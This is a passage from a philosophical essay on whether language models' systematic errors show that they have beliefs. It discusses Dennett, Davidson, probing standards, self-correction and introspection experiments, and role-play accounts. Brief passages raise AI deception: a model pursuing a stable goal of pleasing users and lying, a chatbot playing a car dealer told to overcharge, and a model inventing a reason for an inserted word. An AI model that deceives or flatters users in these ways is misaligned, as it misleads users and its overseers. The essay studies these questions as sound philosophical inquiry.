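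The car-wash error shows how this might work with a language model. Distance affected the models' answers much as it did when walking was a sensible option. That effect isn't explained by supposing that the model doesn't know the car has to be at the car wash, or that it values a walk more than a clean car. The rule "short distances prompt the answer 'walk'" predicts the errors better, and it describes the model's design. For an interpretationist, the regularity of the error therefore counts against explaining it by a false belief about the errand. The same model might still be easiest to predict from the intentional stance when it plays chess or repairs a program.

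The two theories also differ on whether hidden processes matter. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) recounts Dennett's example of two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally's program uses a different computational strategy, so her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Dennett held that ascribing Mary's beliefs to the robots would predict the actions of both equally well. On his view, then, a pattern of errors could show that Sally works differently from Mary without showing that she lacks Mary's beliefs. A representationalist would want to examine Sally's internal processes before deciding whether she has those beliefs.

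### Ordinary irrationality

An obvious problem for Dennett is that people are often irrational. According to Stich, Dennett's principles say that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have and acts rationally on them. But psychologists have found many situations in which people reason badly in predictable ways. Stich (1985) argued that experiments could demonstrate human irrationality, which some philosophers had denied. People who turn over the wrong cards in the Wason task still have beliefs about the cards that we can easily describe. Stich's solution is to keep much of Dennett's idea of an intentional system but drop the idealised rationality.

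Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that by rationality he had never meant perfect logic. He discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change instead of 13. When we point out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, apologise and hand over two more cents, and we expect this only because we treat him as mostly rational. It is much harder to identify the belief behind the mistake, since the boy may know that 25 − 12 = 13 and that a dime and a penny make 11 cents. Dennett thought there may be no exact answer to what the boy believed, and that a full explanation of the slip would have to come from the design stance.

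This reply is convincing about slips but less so about regular errors like those of the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. We can predict that pupil's answers very well by attributing a false belief about how to subtract. Stich's more relaxed view seems better here. But on either view, a language model could make systematic errors and still have beliefs, as long as those beliefs made sense of enough of its other behaviour.

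A system also has to be subject to norms of rationality before it can violate them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish an irrational person, who holds contradictory beliefs, from an arational toaster, to which the norms don't apply. They argue that being false is enough to make a belief defective, but not to make imagining defective, as when you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. A model trained only to predict text might contain a false picture of the world that served its purpose perfectly, because it was simpler than a true one and predicted the text well, and that picture would not be a belief. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth part of the standard for the model's internal states, and so turn some of them into beliefs. On this account, the same false state could be a mistaken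 belief in a chatbot but not in the text predictor it was made from.

### Davidson's demand

Donald Davidson set a stricter requirement for having beliefs than either Fodor or Dennett. He argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and that this requires grasping the difference between true and false beliefs.

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discussed Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, but Davidson denied that it has any beliefs. He contrasted the dog with a person who believes there is a coin in his pocket, finds the pocket empty and is surprised. To be surprised in this sense, the person has to be aware that what he believes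 now differs from what he believed before. The dog may run to the maple if it hears the cat there, but it can do so without any idea that it was wrong.

Davidson's condition is probably too strict as a definition of belief, since it would deny beliefs to babies as well as dogs. But it identifies an ability that would make an error much better evidence of a mind. To show this ability, a model would have to notice a mistake, retract it and adjust related claims. For example, if it retracted the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it should also stop saying that an astronaut there could photograph the wall with an ordinary camera.

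A model that apologises for an error has not necessarily recognised it. Suppose a model retracts 80 per cent of its false answers when a user objects, but also 75 per cent of its true ones. Its retractions are then almost no evidence that it has noticed a mistake, because they depend mainly on the objection.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by Grace Helton, who holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it may seem unable to change its mind. They reply that the chatbot can learn from a conversation through its activations. It might therefore have beliefs while it processes the conversation, even if the information stored in its weights never responds to evidence. The reply is reasonable, but a correction made during a conversation doesn't change the weights. Unless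 the chatbot has some other form of memory, it is likely to make the same systematic error in its next conversation.

### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Ken Tsui (2025) tested the first two parts of this ability in *Self-Correction Bench*. He placed the same mistakes in a user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer, and checked whether the model corrected them. The 14 open-weight models, which had no special training in reasoning, were much better at correcting the user's mistakes than their own. On average, they had a "blind spot" rate of 64.5 per cent for mistakes in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after a mistake reduced the blind spots by 89.3 per cent.

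The models could evidently recognise many of these mistakes but usually continued without correcting them. Tsui suggests this is because their training examples mostly gave correct answers and rarely showed anyone making a mistake and fixing it. The word "Wait" hints that something may be wrong without identifying it, so the model still has to make the correction itself. But because the hint prompts the model to check, the improved results aren't evidence that it notices errors unprompted. To show that a model can tell when it is wrong, researchers would also have to confirm that it leaves correct answers alone after the same hint.

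Some reasoning models do check their work without a hint. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that, during training, its R1-Zero model began to stop and re-examine earlier steps, although the developers had rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during the same training. The rise can't be attributed to re-examination alone, because the model also learned to reason at greater length. But re-examining earlier steps is the sort of behaviour Davidson's condition would lead us to look for, and rewarding correct results was apparently enough to produce it.

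In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied whether models compare what they wrote with what they had intended to write. In one experiment, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model tended to call the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it.

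If the model's answer had depended only on whether the word fitted the text, changing those activations should have made no difference. The answer seems to have depended on a record of the model's earlier state, which comes closer to the contrast between past and present belief that Davidson described. But the ability is unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey added a concept to Claude Opus 4.1's activations, and the model detected it in only about 20 per cent of trials. He also asked the models directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often they notice such changes unprompted. None of these three experiments measured whether a model that retracts one claim also corrects the claims that depend on it.

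### Four standards for a belief

Psychologists and economists can pay people to reveal what they believe. Suppose that someone is 70 per cent sure of a claim and states a probability x. We pay

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

The person earns 79 cents on average by answering 0.7, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A language model can't be paid and may not want the money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose that such a state is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

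Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things we expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we would start with talk about whether it is raining rather than talk about monetary policy. If the state were wrong about nearly everything, it couldn't help explain the model's success, and we would have no reason to call it a belief. An accurate state can still be wrong in a limited, patterned way. Once researchers have found a state that is right about settled facts, they can use it to look for subjects the model is systematically wrong about.

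Popular myths could be especially useful for testing whether a model's internal state tracks truth or popular opinion. A state that means "most people believe this" would agree with one that means "this is true" on almost any list of familiar facts, but they would differ on the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space. If a model's state marked the myth as true, it might be tracking popular opinion, or it might be tracking truth and be mistaken. If it marked the myth as false while the model repeated it, the model would have the right information but fail to use it.

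Belief-like states should also be coherent. A model should represent "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven" as both true or both false, and how it represents two sentences should be consistent with how it represents their conjunction. An error that persists when researchers reword a sentence, and that leads to matching errors about what the sentence implies, is better evidence of a false belief than an error that depends on the wording. Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier probes failed on negated sentences even after some training on other negations, although the fault could be in the probes rather than the models. Coherence alone is not enough to show belief, because a model could also coherently represent what is true in a fictional world.

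Uniformity requires the model to mark truth the same way across subjects. If a model used one code for cities and another for numbers, a probe trained on cities might wrongly indicate that the model has false beliefs about numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this problem even within a single subject, since the direction in the model's activations that marked truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, which better methods of reading activations could make easier to meet. A model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, but without a single internal state that plays the role of belief.

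Finally, the model has to use the state as we would expect it to use a belief. Suppose someone wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, the error suggests that it was relying on that state. The test is harder when we don't know the system's goals, because a liar and an honest adviser give different answers even though true beliefs help them both.

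A systematic error by itself therefore doesn't meet any of the four standards. Such errors are most informative when the same false state explains them across different wordings and tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four standards, and they think attributing beliefs to models would be much less helpful if none does.

Goldstein and Levinstein are similarly cautious. They conclude that language models represent the world but that the evidence about whether they have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. Their main worry is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. If the second reply is right, a false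 answer might be a lie, in which case it wouldn't show a false belief.

Agents that write and test software over many steps strengthen the case that AI models have beliefs and desires, because they make plans and revise them when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such agents often start each session without memory of the last. They expect the question to be easier to settle on a representationalist view, because researchers can examine a model's internal states far more closely than a person's.

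### Explaining the mind away

Critics often argue that a model only predicts the next token, so its successes don't require a mind and its mistakes show that it doesn't have one. Grzankowski and colleagues call the appeal to training or mechanism the etiological strategy. They think it works only if the non-mental explanation competes with the mental one and is better. We can explain a person's actions in terms of brain cells without concluding that the person has no beliefs. The claim that a model predicts tokens is also consistent with any output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to work out which mistakes the model will make.

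A specific hypothesis about pattern matching predicts mistakes, but people make some of the same ones. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a surgeon can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle had been changed to say the mother was dead. In both cases, a familiar question seems to have prompted a familiar answer too quickly. People who make the Moses mistake still have beliefs about Noah, so a model's mistake on the riddle doesn't by itself show that the model has no beliefs about the surgeon.

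In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks critics to say in advance what would change their minds. The laws of probability support this demand. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some mental capacity and a 50 per cent chance that it will pass a test, and would lower the first figure to 20 per cent if it failed. To be consistent, the critic would have to raise that figure to 40 per cent if the model passed. Someone who counts every error against a mind but dismisses every success as mimicry is not treating the test as evidence.

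Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs on modest grounds, a position they call "modest inflationism". Someone with a richer account of belief, for instance one on which contrary evidence feels unpleasant, will draw a different conclusion from the same errors. Their position makes clear which claim the evidence has to support, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about belief.

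### Whose mistake is it?

A false statement may also belong to a character the model is playing. Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* describes a GPT model that researchers asked about its anxieties. It replied that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. The answer was false as a report about the model, which has no heart or palms, but it was fine as a line for a character with stage fright.

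Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 understanding everything a chatbot says as role play. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without attributing that mistake to the actor. They imagined a chatbot told to overcharge for cars, though its weights encode what the cars are worth. The dealer it plays is lying, but in their view the model itself does not intend to deceive anyone.

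Marks and colleagues (2026) develop a related view, that a model first learns to simulate many characters and is then trained further to favour one of them, a helpful assistant. They support it with evidence that internal representations of a character's traits affect what the model writes. They leave open whether the model behind the assistant resembles an actor with goals of its own or produces characters without having any goals.

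Role play could explain an error in which the model has the correct information but gives a false answer. Suppose we ask a model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, first having it answer as a gullible tourist and then as an astronomer. If its internal state represents the myth as false both times, but it repeats the myth only as the tourist, role play explains the error. If it also repeats the myth as the astronomer, and researchers find no accurate internal state, role play explains much less, because a model can't give a character knowledge that the model itself lacks.

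Berger and Dung warn that such tests are difficult in general, because role play closely resembles intentional behaviour and supporters of the role-play explanation often don't specify what it predicts. Roles can also be nested, as when a model playing the assistant pretends to be someone else. Until researchers can separate these possibilities, a chatbot's false statement is weak evidence about what the model itself believes.

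### Errors without experience

Simple devices can misrepresent things. If someone puts a lamp under a thermostat in a cold room, the thermostat registers warmth and leaves the heating off. Its function is to track the room's temperature, so on a teleosemantic theory its state is false. Few people would conclude that it has a mind or feels warm. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly accept that robot vacuum cleaners may partly meet some of the conditions for representation.

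Dennett's critics worry that his intentional stance applies too easily to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs is legitimate only if it unites events that otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism explains everything it does. A driver who believes that an open bridge is closed may take a detour, leave home early and warn a friend, and only the belief connects these actions. A systematic error is therefore better evidence of a belief when it appears in many different kinds of behaviour.

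Even that wouldn't establish consciousness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects that they say they can't see. If a prism shifted the light from an object, they would presumably point to the wrong place. Their brains would then misrepresent where the object was, even though they weren't conscious of seeing it. If this can happen in a person, who is conscious of other things, a false state in a network is no evidence that the network is conscious of anything.

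What a chatbot says about its experiences doesn't fill this gap. Grzankowski and colleagues think the etiological strategy is most plausible here, because the training text is full of people describing their feelings, and a model could learn to write such descriptions without having feelings. Consciousness may also require different representations to be highly integrated.

Whether a system has moral status is a further question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that we can harm something by frustrating its desires, and add that consciousness may also be necessary. An argument from errors to moral status would therefore need a premise that the system has not only states that can be false, but also desires, or experiences that are good or bad for it. It would also need the moral premise that having these desires or experiences is enough for the system's interests to count. And it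 would have to identify whose interests they are, since the model, a single conversation and the character the model plays are all candidates. Experiments on wrong turns or miscounted legs don't support any of these premises.
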